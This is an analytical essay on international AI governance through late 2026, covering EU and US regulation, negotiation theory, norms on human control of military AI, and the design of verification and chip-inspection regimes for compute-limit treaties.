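*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread, both through companies applying them outside the EU and through other governments adopting similar rules. It also predicted that the EU would have more influence than the United States or China. Four years later, Chatham House judged that the effect had "yet to materialize" in AI. Many governments that might have copied the EU's AI Act have instead dropped binding regulation, worked through other regional bodies, or dealt directly with the United States or China.

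Foreign laws offer mixed evidence on whether other governments copy the EU's AI rules. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" uses much as the EU does on high-risk ones. Korean legislators had worked on the subject for years, however, so the resemblance does not prove copying. Colorado passed a law in 2024 with a similar high-risk category but replaced it in May 2026 with one based mainly on notices to the public. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

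The evidence about companies is better. Most leading American developers signed the EU code, and the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which anyone outside the EU can also read. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers that had signed the code, or a safety agreement with a US federal agency, as complying with the state's requirements. This resembles the lobbying Bradford describes, though OpenAI wanted to avoid a second set of duties more than to raise California's standards.

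It is harder to show that the code made models sold elsewhere safer. Many of its measures resemble what companies had promised in Seoul a year earlier, so a company that tests its models worldwide may be keeping that promise rather than following the code. Convincing evidence would be a measure that a developer adopted only when the European duty took effect and then applied in countries that did not require it.

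### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Most of the duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. The delay does not cover the duties on frontier models.

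The Commission's stated reason was that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. The long delays at the European standards bodies are documented.

Industry pressure is also well documented, though its effect is harder to measure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a similar pause four months later. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, reaching $175 million. Lobbying and missing standards may both have contributed to the Commission's proposal, since companies could cite the missing standards when they asked for more time.

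Chatham House also mentions fear of an American backlash. Trump had threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies, so that fear could have influenced the proposal. The best-known threats of 2026 came too late to do so:

- In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).
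- In July American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.
- Later that month Trump announced an investigation, citing unfair fines on technology companies, as CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports.

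Their stated targets were digital taxes, platform laws and fines, not the AI Act. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed a tariff of up to 15 per cent on the EU for a different reason, excess manufacturing capacity. According to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026), the rate could rise to 20 per cent if Washington finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. The EU promised in its 2025 trade deal to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", so Washington might use the higher rate as leverage over digital rules, though it has not yet done so over the AI Act.

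A threat against one digital law may still make officials more cautious about another. To establish that this happened with the Omnibus, researchers would need internal papers showing that the Commission changed its plans because of American objections.

### Putnam's two-level game

Domestic politics limits what negotiators demand and what they can accept. Putnam (1988) describes an international negotiation as a game at two tables. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table. The other table seats the legislators, agencies, interest groups and voters whose support the leader needs to carry out a deal. The win-set is Putnam's term for the agreements that would win enough support at home. It works like an acceptance range, except that the leader and people at home both set its limits.

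"Ratification" in this sense can be a formal vote or simply the cooperation of people who could wreck a deal. It need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving a naval treaty.

A small win-set makes a deal less likely but can improve its terms for the state that has it. In the earlier example, suppose the president of state A would accept any rule from 0 to 6, but A's legislature would reject anything above 4. The other states then cannot get a 5 or a 6, so the president can refuse those rules without seeming unreasonable. But if the legislature's limit fell to 2 and the states that want strong rules refused anything below 3 because it would give false reassurance, there would be no deal.

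American negotiators used the need for Senate approval as leverage in the talks over the Panama Canal. The Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Carter warned their leader that further concessions would endanger ratification. The tactic works best when the other side can see for itself that the domestic limit is real.

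Domestic politics makes a government's promises less reliable. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, from involuntary defection, in which it cannot get the agreement approved. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, the United States agreed to abolish a method of valuing certain imports, but Congress never approved the change. Inspectors can help with voluntary defection, but not with a legislature's refusal to approve an agreement.

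### The American Senate after the 2026 elections

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, or 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. The International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) counted at least 54 Senate seats for them, with two races still open. Even if Democrats won both, a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes. Trump would also have to want a treaty, because senators cannot negotiate or ratify one without the president.

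Trump might find Senate votes for an AI treaty more easily than a Democrat would. Republican senators who would reject a Democrat's treaty as globalist might accept the same text from a president who has spent years attacking globalism. *The Ratification Premium* examines the old idea that hawkish leaders can make peace with an enemy more easily because their own side trusts them, and argues that dovish presidents can partly make up the difference by striking deals with other politicians.

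A president can avoid a Senate vote by making a political commitment instead of a treaty, as Trump has done with China. This is quicker, but the next president can drop the commitment. Unlike a ratified treaty, a political commitment also does not override conflicting state law, so foreign governments cannot rely on it to change what California requires.

Most ordinary bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Democrats had won at least 258 seats in the House by 22 November, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), but overriding a veto takes 290 votes there if every member votes. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) therefore predicts hearings and subpoenas before major laws. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48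 hours.

The election is uncertain evidence of public demand for AI rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Yet Scripps News' *Democrats will win control of US House, retaking control from Republicans* (2026) attributes the result to living costs, petrol prices and the war in Iran. Voters can have several reasons at once, and opposing a local data centre does not imply supporting an international safety standard.

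Congress may also limit what a president can offer. Crowell & Moring expects that Congress may restrict AI chip exports before the new members take their seats in January. Access to chips is one of the few things Washington could trade for Chinese concessions on safety, so such a law would leave its negotiators with less to offer.

### State laws and attempts to override them

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states have written their own. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois has restricted discriminatory uses of AI in employment. New York will impose duties similar to California's from January 2027.

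Companies that operate nationwide would prefer a single standard, and the Trump administration has tried to override state laws with federal authority. After a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation failed in 2025, the administration turned to measures that did not need a vote in Congress, while legislators drafted narrower bills.

| Date | Measure | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | Created a task force to sue states; withheld some broadband money from those with "onerous" AI laws |
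| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Would block new state duties on developers in three areas for three years |
| July 2026 | Proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Would treat a state law as overridden where it conflicts with federal regulation |

Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the objections of EPIC, a privacy group, which maintains that only Congress can override state law. No court had ruled on the question by late November, but pressure may lead states to change their laws without a ruling. Colorado rewrote its law while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, though the timing alone does not show that the suits caused the rewrite.

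Kelley (2026) reported the introduction of the FRONTIER Act in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The Act would deregulate in part, but it would also require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that the federal rule be a minimum, with stricter state laws left in force.

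*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, answered that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. Democratic control makes broad federal pre-emption less likely, so the state laws will probably remain the baseline for now.

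### Domestic limits in China and Europe

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but it does not act as an independent check on the Communist Party. Ratification in Putnam's wider sense probably depends more on the party leadership, the military and the security services, which would probably be the main opponents of inspection. A Chinese negotiator who claims to have no room for concessions may be telling the truth, but these groups deliberate in secret, so foreign governments cannot check the claim by counting votes, as they can in Washington.

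China also has binding AI rules at home. Since 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to follow content rules and, in many cases, pass a security assessment. Officials can therefore support oversight by Chinese regulators while rejecting it from foreigners.

The European Commission negotiates within limits set by the member governments, and major agreements also need the European Parliament's consent. Parliament approved the Council of Europe's AI convention by a comfortable margin. Winning Parliament's consent is easier than keeping national governments behind strict rules when they want to attract AI companies, as France did at the summit it hosted.

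### How a rule at home changes what companies want abroad

A domestic rule can turn an opponent of international standards into a supporter. Suppose complying costs a company 3 units, and it loses another 2 in sales because foreign rivals do not have to comply. The company would prefer no rule anywhere. But if it cannot get its own government to repeal the rule, it gains 2 if its rivals are bound too.

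In 1977, Congress banned American exporters from bribing foreign officials. This put them at a disadvantage because European competitors could still pay bribes and, in some countries, even deduct them from tax. American companies and officials pressed for a common rule, and the OECD countries signed an anti-bribery convention in 1997. The United States supported the Basel capital accord, which set minimum capital for banks, for a similar reason.

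The same reasoning applies to governments. The AI Act already binds EU companies, so the EU would gain if other parties to the Council of Europe's convention also applied the convention to private companies. Bradford therefore expects the EU to seek treaties where its market power does not reach the countries where European exporters compete.

Companies will lobby for such treaties only if they believe the domestic rule will last. While the US federal government tries to override state laws and the EU postpones its own requirements, a developer may do better to spend its money lobbying for repeal or further delay. If the new Congress passed a federal law that its successors were unlikely to undo, American developers would have a stronger reason to ask for the same requirements in China.

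## Norms, public argument and scientific assessment

Governments sometimes accept a rule even though nobody has paid them to or can force them to. One possible reason is a norm, a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave. A government that would rather ignore a norm may still find it difficult to contradict in public, especially after endorsing it.

### How a public promise can trap a government

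Schimmelfennig's *The Community Trap* (2001) applies this idea to the European Union's decision to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members, Britain, Denmark and Germany, wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies to poorer newcomers, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had little to bargain with. Most of them did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, but they accounted for only about 5 per cent of its members' external trade. Yet in 1993 the EU made their membership an official objective, and in 1998 it opened detailed negotiations with five of them.

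Schimmelfennig attributes this to rhetorical action, the strategic use of arguments based on norms. If it succeeds, the opponents are caught by their own earlier words, which is known as rhetorical entrapment:

1. An actor commits itself to a norm in public. From the beginning, the European Community had presented itself as a union for all of Europe's liberal democracies.
2. Others cite the commitment against the actor's present conduct. The applicants and their supporters pointed to the gap between the Community's promises and its reluctance to admit them.
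3. The actor's reputation will suffer if it contradicts itself. The reluctant members could not openly oppose enlargement without losing credibility within the Community.
4. The actor concedes, although it has not changed its mind. The reluctant governments stopped resisting enlargement in principle.

A government can try to escape at the third step by playing down the norm, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies or citing a competing one. This is harder when the norm is clear and the government has relied on it before. The Seoul commitments were unclear about timing, so Google could deny breaking them because they set no deadline for publishing test results.

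The first five applicants chosen had the best ratings for political rights and civil liberties, which broadly supports Schimmelfennig's explanation. Lithuania's record was as good, but it had to wait, and the Commission cited its weaker economy. Schimmelfennig worked from public statements, however, and concedes that he had no direct evidence that governments gave way to protect their credibility. Because entrapment silences opponents, his best indicator was often the absence of objections, but governments can also stop objecting because they no longer care.

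Eight of the countries joined in 2004. The EU at first paid farmers in the new member states only a quarter of the usual direct subsidies, and it let existing members restrict workers from those states for up to seven years. Through these terms, the reluctant governments regained some of what they could not defend in principle.

### Pressure or persuasion

The political scientist Thomas Risse makes a stronger claim, that argument can change what negotiators want. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, he argues that negotiators sometimes try to work out together what is true or right, and will revise their aims if given a good enough reason. This requires some shared experience or values, and participants who do not rely on rank or threats. Risse also thinks that negotiators who begin with rhetoric can become more open-minded, because each side has to answer the other's points.

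Power affects who may speak and whose arguments others take seriously. In the UN Security Council, Cameroon has to work much harder than the United States to win support for the same point. Risse accepts this, but asks whether power explains the result. If a strong state hears a weaker state's argument and then changes its position against its own apparent interests, persuasion is a plausible explanation.

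His main example from diplomacy is the 1990 negotiations on German unification. Soviet leaders at first rejected NATO membership for a united Germany. In May, President George H. W. Bush reminded Mikhail Gorbachev that under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 every state could choose its alliances, and Gorbachev agreed, to his advisers' surprise. But the Soviet Union had signed the Helsinki Act, so his agreement could equally be entrapment. West Germany also guaranteed a large loan and later paid to rehouse Soviet troops, so ordinary bargaining may explain much of the result.

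The earlier example shows how pressure and persuasion can produce the same concession. State A has an ideal rule of 3, loses 1 point without an agreement and accepts rules from 2 to 4. If public criticism makes refusing 1 point worse, A accepts rules from 1 to 5. If argument instead convinces A that the ideal is 4, A loses 2 points without an agreement and accepts rules from 2 to 6. A would sign a rule of 5 in both cases. But a government that gave way to criticism still prefers 3, and will reject a rule of 5 again once the criticism stops.

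Other evidence could separate the two:

| Evidence | Expected under entrapment | Expected under persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Private papers | The government still prefers the weaker rule | Its preference has changed |
| What it tells different audiences | Its reasons vary | Its reasons stay much the same |
| Talks on the details | It looks for exceptions | It helps make the rule work |
| After criticism ends | It tries to withdraw or do less | It keeps the rule |

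Ulbert, Risse and Mueller (2004) argued that researchers can show that argument influenced the talks by studying the settings in which it takes effect, without establishing negotiators' motives. This makes the research more practical, but motives still matter for predicting whether a concession will last.

### Why states choose soft law

Most norms on AI have entered international texts as soft law. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that states often choose soft law for its own advantages, rather than merely as a fallback when they fail to agree on a treaty. They rate law as harder or softer on three dimensions: how strongly it obliges states, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. By these measures, the Council of Europe's AI convention is hard only on obligation. Its clause on private companies is imprecise, and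 no court enforces the convention.

Hard law makes a promise more credible, which matters most when states are tempted to cheat. But it takes longer to negotiate, restricts governments more, and may commit them to rules that turn out badly. Soft law is easier to agree on, lets governments learn before they commit, and helps those with different interests to compromise. These advantages suit frontier AI well, because the science changes quickly and governments connect the technology with national security. But the temptation to cheat is also strong, which by the same theory is a reason to want hard law.

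Voluntary international rules can become binding after governments have tried them. In 1989 two UN agencies started a voluntary scheme that let countries refuse imports of listed hazardous chemicals and pesticides. Nine years later, governments made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so the binding rules did not bring in every strong state.

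Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, expect this kind of progress mainly where powerful states agree. When powerful states disagree, each promotes its own rules in the forum that suits it, and states may write new soft law to undermine hard law they dislike. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the EU over genetically modified food. Such conflicts make hard law less certain. They also turn soft-law talks into tough bargaining, because a nonbinding text may later help one side in another forum. This helps explain the dispute in Geneva over whether the definition of autonomous weapons should apply outside the draft.

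Their argument implies that an AI rule on reporting incidents is more likely to become binding than one giving the UN authority, since the United States and China both want incident reporting but disagree about UN authority.

### "Human control" in successive texts

Few governments openly oppose human control of AI, at least in war. Governments disagree about who must control which decision, at what stage, and with how much time and information. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, but governments have mostly preferred other wording.

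| Text | Wording | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department directive, 2012, revised 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Names commanders and operators, but leaves "appropriate" open |
| Principles agreed by the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), 2019 | "Human responsibility" for decisions on using weapons | Less precise: someone can be responsible without controlling the attack |
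| US declaration on military AI, February 2023 | "Human control and involvement" in actions critical to nuclear decisions | Narrower in scope, but covers the information behind a decision as well as its execution |
| Revised US declaration, November 2023 | Nuclear sentence removed | The specific commitment disappears |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Identifies one decision, but leaves out the information behind it |
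| CCW experts' drafts, 2024 and 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Combines two terms, but the qualifier leaves room for interpretation |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Humans "involved"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | Wider in scope, but vaguer about what the person must do |

Bessent described the last of these in more than one way in the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a single drone strike. He later mentioned only the launch of a "major military operation". Under the second version, an officer could approve an offensive and let software choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because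 it includes someone who only watches a screen.

Between the 2024 and 2026 statements, the two governments extended the norm from nuclear weapons to other military action and made it less precise. The EU's AI Act shows that more precise wording is possible. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to override or stop it. For some facial recognition systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act does not cover military uses, and the EU has postponed these requirements.

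Entrapment could explain the pattern in the military texts. Once nearly every government has endorsed human control, opposing it is embarrassing, so a reluctant government argues over adjectives and exceptions instead. American and Russian delegates removed the requirement to check targets from the Geneva draft without having to reject the general principle of human control.

### What a shared scientific assessment can do

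Negotiators who disagree about the facts can miss a deal that both sides would prefer. Suppose state A would lose 20 points in an AI accident, any agreement would prevent the accident, and A loses 1 point without a rule even if no accident happens. If A puts the chance of an accident at 5 per cent, it expects to lose 2 points without a rule, so it accepts rules up to 5. If an assessment convinces A that the chance is 15 per cent, its expected loss rises to 4 points and its limit to 7. An assessment that put the chance at 1 per cent would lower the limit to just over 4, so better evidence does not always favour stronger rules.

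Scientists can change the range of acceptable rules but cannot decide which of those rules is fair or how much risk a country should bear. Governments that accept the same estimate can still disagree about who should slow down. However, a shared assessment makes it harder for them to use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for refusing to negotiate.

#### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

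Britain commissions the International AI Safety Report and houses its secretariat in the AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio, who also helped write the EU code, chairs the report. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

For the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of an advisory panel. Australia, for example, nominated Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Members help set the report's scope and review drafts, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes their contribution as technical feedback only and endorses no policy. The independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International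 AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Each government can try to dilute the wording, but will find it harder to disown the result later. The AI report can be worded more freely, but no government has to defend the findings as its own.

IISD's list of panel members includes China, India, France, Germany and Japan, but not the United States. Washington backed the report's first full edition in January 2025 but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed. The American absence does not weaken the science, but other governments can no longer cite American participation when they use the report in talks with Washington.

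The first full edition recorded wide disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems operate without anyone being able to control them. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought the possible harm serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition also reported that economists disagree about jobs. Some expect new work to make up for what AI replaces, while others expect lower employment and wages. A government can cite whichever side suits it, but hiding such disagreements would make the report less credible.

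#### Did negotiators use it?

There is little evidence that negotiators used the report. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which announced the new edition on 3 February, said the report's findings would "inform discussions" at the New Delhi summit. Bengio presented the report there. Brookings notes that it discusses model evaluations, dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer adds safeguards once a model reaches a set level of capability.

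None of these became a commitment in the New Delhi declaration. Negotiators also had little time to use the new edition, because a text essentially identical to the final one existed by 10 February. Earlier drafts showing a delegation citing the report to propose or defend wording would be better evidence of its influence. The UN's scientific panel may more easily influence governments in UN talks, but it has just begun its work.

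### The realist objection

Realists doubt that norms restrain strong states at all. In their view, a powerful government endorses a norm when it gives up nothing by doing so, perhaps to look responsible or to put pressure on a rival. It avoids precise wording, and when the norm would stop it from doing something it values, it reinterprets the norm or drops it. Weaker states may criticise it, but they cannot do it enough harm to change its behaviour. If realists are right, a norm may last for years only because no powerful government has yet had a strong reason to break it.

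American policy since January 2025 supports much of this. Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His administration then declined to sign the Paris statement, withdrew American backing from the scientific report, and voted against a UN process on autonomous weapons that the United States had not opposed in 2024. Earlier American signatures did little to prevent these moves.

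But American power hardly changed between Biden's last months in office and Trump's first. The two administrations wanted different things, which a theory based on power alone does not explain. A realist can answer that the earlier commitments were so weak that a new government could drop them without consequences. Entrapment also explains this case poorly, because Trump's officials did not feel bound by Biden's promises and gained support at home by rejecting global governance.

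Even so, the new administration appealed to norms to defend its position. Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues find four ethical themes in Vance's Paris speech, including fair competition, free speech and better jobs for workers. Schimmelfennig described this tactic of citing competing norms. It gave critics new promises to cite, and Tasioulas and his colleagues questioned whether the administration would act against monopolies or protect workers. The Paris statement had called for less market concentration and for AI that benefits workers, yet the United States refused to sign it.

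Some earlier commitments survived the change of government. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute, but Brookings reports that the institute still convenes an international network of its counterparts. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to give priority to AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The Pentagon's rule on human judgement, introduced under Obama, remained in force throughout Trump's first term, and Biden's administration kept the rule's central phrase. Trump's understanding with Xi also extended a norm that Biden had endorsed.

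Realists can argue that these norms survived because they demanded little of states. They can point out that American delegates in Geneva resisted the principle of human control once it became specific enough to restrict how armies choose targets. Institutionalists can reply that the Pentagon's rule has become part of how officials review new weapons, so a later government would have to change established procedures to abandon it.

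A better test of the norm would be a war in which human approval slowed American or Chinese forces against a faster, automated enemy. If commanders kept meaningful control despite losing an advantage, the realist explanation would be hard to defend. However, they could still claim to have followed the 2026 wording if they kept only a formal approval at the start of each operation.

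## Verification, enforcement and exit

A state may want every country to follow a safety rule and still refuse to sign it, because it cannot tell whether its rivals would comply. It needs to watch them more closely when they could gain more by cheating before anyone finds out.

### How soon cheating must come to light

Suppose two states agree to limit the training of AI models. In any month, a state's payoff is one of three amounts:

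- R, if both states comply.
- T, if it cheats undetected while the other complies.
- P, if the agreement has broken down and neither state is limited.

T, the payoff from cheating while the other state complies, is larger than R, the payoff when both comply, and R is larger than P, the payoff after the agreement breaks down. The weight δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff next month counts compared with the same payoff now. It is lower for a government that is impatient or doubts the relationship will last. If a state cheats, the other finds out after *k* months and abandons the agreement for good.

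A state that always complies gets R every month, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat gets T for *k* months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + δ<sup>k</sup>P]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when R ≥ T(1 − δ<sup>k</sup>) + δ<sup>k</sup>P, or, rearranged:

δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The right-hand side is the monthly gain from cheating, divided by what the cheating state loses each month once the other state finds out. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it equals 0.5. If δ is 0.9 a month, the other state must discover the cheating within six months, since 0.9<sup>6</sup> is 0.53 and 0.9<sup>7</sup> is 0.48. If δ is 0.8, it must do so within three months.

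| Case | Threshold | Longest delay at δ = 0.9 | Longest delay at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 | 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Cheating pays more (T = 9) | 0.75 | 2 months | 1 month |
| The state does better without a deal (P = 2) | 0.67 | 3 months | 1 month |
| The terms suit the state less (R = 2) | 0.75 | 2 months | 1 month |

In the third case, a strong actor has a high walk-away value. It has less to fear from a breakdown, so its rivals must be able to detect its violations sooner, which usually means closer inspection. Its high walk-away value also lets it refuse inspection more easily than other actors can.

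### Why a long relationship also makes bargaining harder

Institutionalists have used this kind of reasoning to argue that regular meetings and lasting organisations help states cooperate by raising δ and shortening the delay. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) accepted that this helps states enforce an agreement, but argued that they must first choose which agreement to enforce, and that expecting a long future together can make that choice harder.

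In his model, two states have two possible deals, each better for one of them, and both hold out until one gives in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. When both states care more about the future, they hold out longer, because each places more value on the years it would spend under the better deal and loses less by waiting. In one of his examples, leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year and, in the slowest case, reach agreement within a year 63 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a discount of 5 per cent would double the average wait from one year to two and cut that chance to about 39 per cent.

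Trade talks fit this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. But the model allows only two deals. As Fearon acknowledged, models in which states can also propose compromises give conflicting results, and in some the parties agree at once.

His argument also helps explain why vague texts are so common. States that expect any deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The AI summit declarations are consistent with this explanation, but also with governments simply not wanting limits. If Washington and Beijing began to argue seriously over a numerical limit, such as a cap on computing power, it would suggest that both thought the limit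 could be enforced.

### When one breach could end the contest

The condition for compliance assumes that the victim can still punish a cheat after discovering it. Suppose the cheat has a probability *p* of gaining, before it is discovered, a lead too large for anyone to punish it, after which it keeps receiving 5 a month. With the original payoffs, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5/(1 − *p*). If *p* is one quarter, the longest safe delay at δ = 0.9 falls from six months to three. If *p* is one half, the threshold reaches 1, so even discovery within a month would not deter cheating.

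Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI will make one possible, but note that rivals may act on the fear of it. They also argue that ordinary promises would not reassure those rivals. Reputation and future dealings usually hold states to their word, but they matter much less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Its intentions may also change once overwhelming power is within reach.

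The risks of the race itself could still deter a breach. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie (2025) modelled two blocs deciding whether to leave an agreement and race. They assumed that winning was worth about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and that whoever left first had at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. A perceived 10 per cent risk of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both in the agreement. The margin is narrow, because if defeat and catastrophe were both worth nothing, racing would be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for staying. The agreement is therefore stable only if governments consider a catastrophe clearly worse than losing to a rival, or put their chance of winning below 75 per cent.

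### What could be checked

The most detailed plan for checking compliance with an AI agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with 15 articles. Some of the methods they and other researchers describe are already available, while the rest are still proposals.

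| Subject | Available methods | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite and heat images, electricity use, visits | Declaration of every large site to an international body |
| Chips | Supply-chain records, counts on site | A register that follows each chip until its destruction |
| Training runs | Inspectors examine code and equipment on site | Chips that report how their owners used them |
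| Test results | Evaluators repeat tests if the developer gives them access | Chips that certify test results |
| Incidents | Reports from developers, victims and whistleblowers | Secure international channels and asylum for whistleblowers |

Large data centres are the easiest to find because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity. The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site. A cluster of 16 would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>, above which the draft bans training. But if a state hid 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, and linked them efficiently, it could reach 10<sup>24</sup> in about a week. Inspectors would therefore have to find the chips before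 training began, because a week leaves almost no time to detect a run in progress.

Chips already sold are a particular problem. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate them from sales records, power consumption and tips. They reject voluntary declarations because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also judged that methods of checking chips remotely were at an early stage in 2025, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

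Better methods would also make a fixed limit on computing less effective. By one estimate, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a hidden cluster could do the same work at one-ninth the size. The draft therefore also restricts some research, and would have officials interview researchers and monitor where they work. The institute estimates that leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them may be feasible. A handful of people trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

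Incident counts are the weakest evidence of compliance. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, but it can be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep restrictions could also stage an incident. An incident channel like the one between the United States and China can give useful warning, but it does not prove that a government has reported everything.

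### The objection that inspection exposes secrets

An inspector who can tell what a company trained may also learn how to copy it. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had the same objection to nuclear inspections. When an American envoy assured him that inspectors would not spy, he replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese" (quoted in Fearon). China refuses to let outsiders see model weights or training processes because of a similar fear.

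Under the draft treaty, inspectors would examine code and data under supervision and could not take storage devices or data away. The inspected country would have to approve the members of any team investigating a suspected violation, and would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the treaty's technical body would have to pass all the information it received to the two strongest powers, the United States and China, so other countries' secrets would have little protection from them. Scher and colleagues themselves list leaks among the treaty's risks.

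Chips with built-in controls could reduce this conflict between openness and secrecy. Aarne and Petrie propose placing a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip to confirm particular facts, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. Governments would then have to trust the processor. Many people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so China would have reason to fear a hidden flaw in an American design. To address this, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if their results differed.

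Inspecting the chips as they leave the factory would not catch every attack. If inspectors took apart one chip in a thousand and a state had tampered with a thousand chips, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. That might expose a plan to train a large model in secret. But stealing a model from the system might take only one compromised chip, which inspectors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking.

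### Three recent designs

The draft treaty, Finke's analysis of how restrictions might end, and the proposal to build controls into chips differ most in who must be trusted and how easily a party can leave.

| Design | Who decides | What is checked | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A council, at first only the US and China, by consensus | Chips, training runs, research and suspected sites | 12 months' notice after "extraordinary events"; it must give up its large chip clusters |
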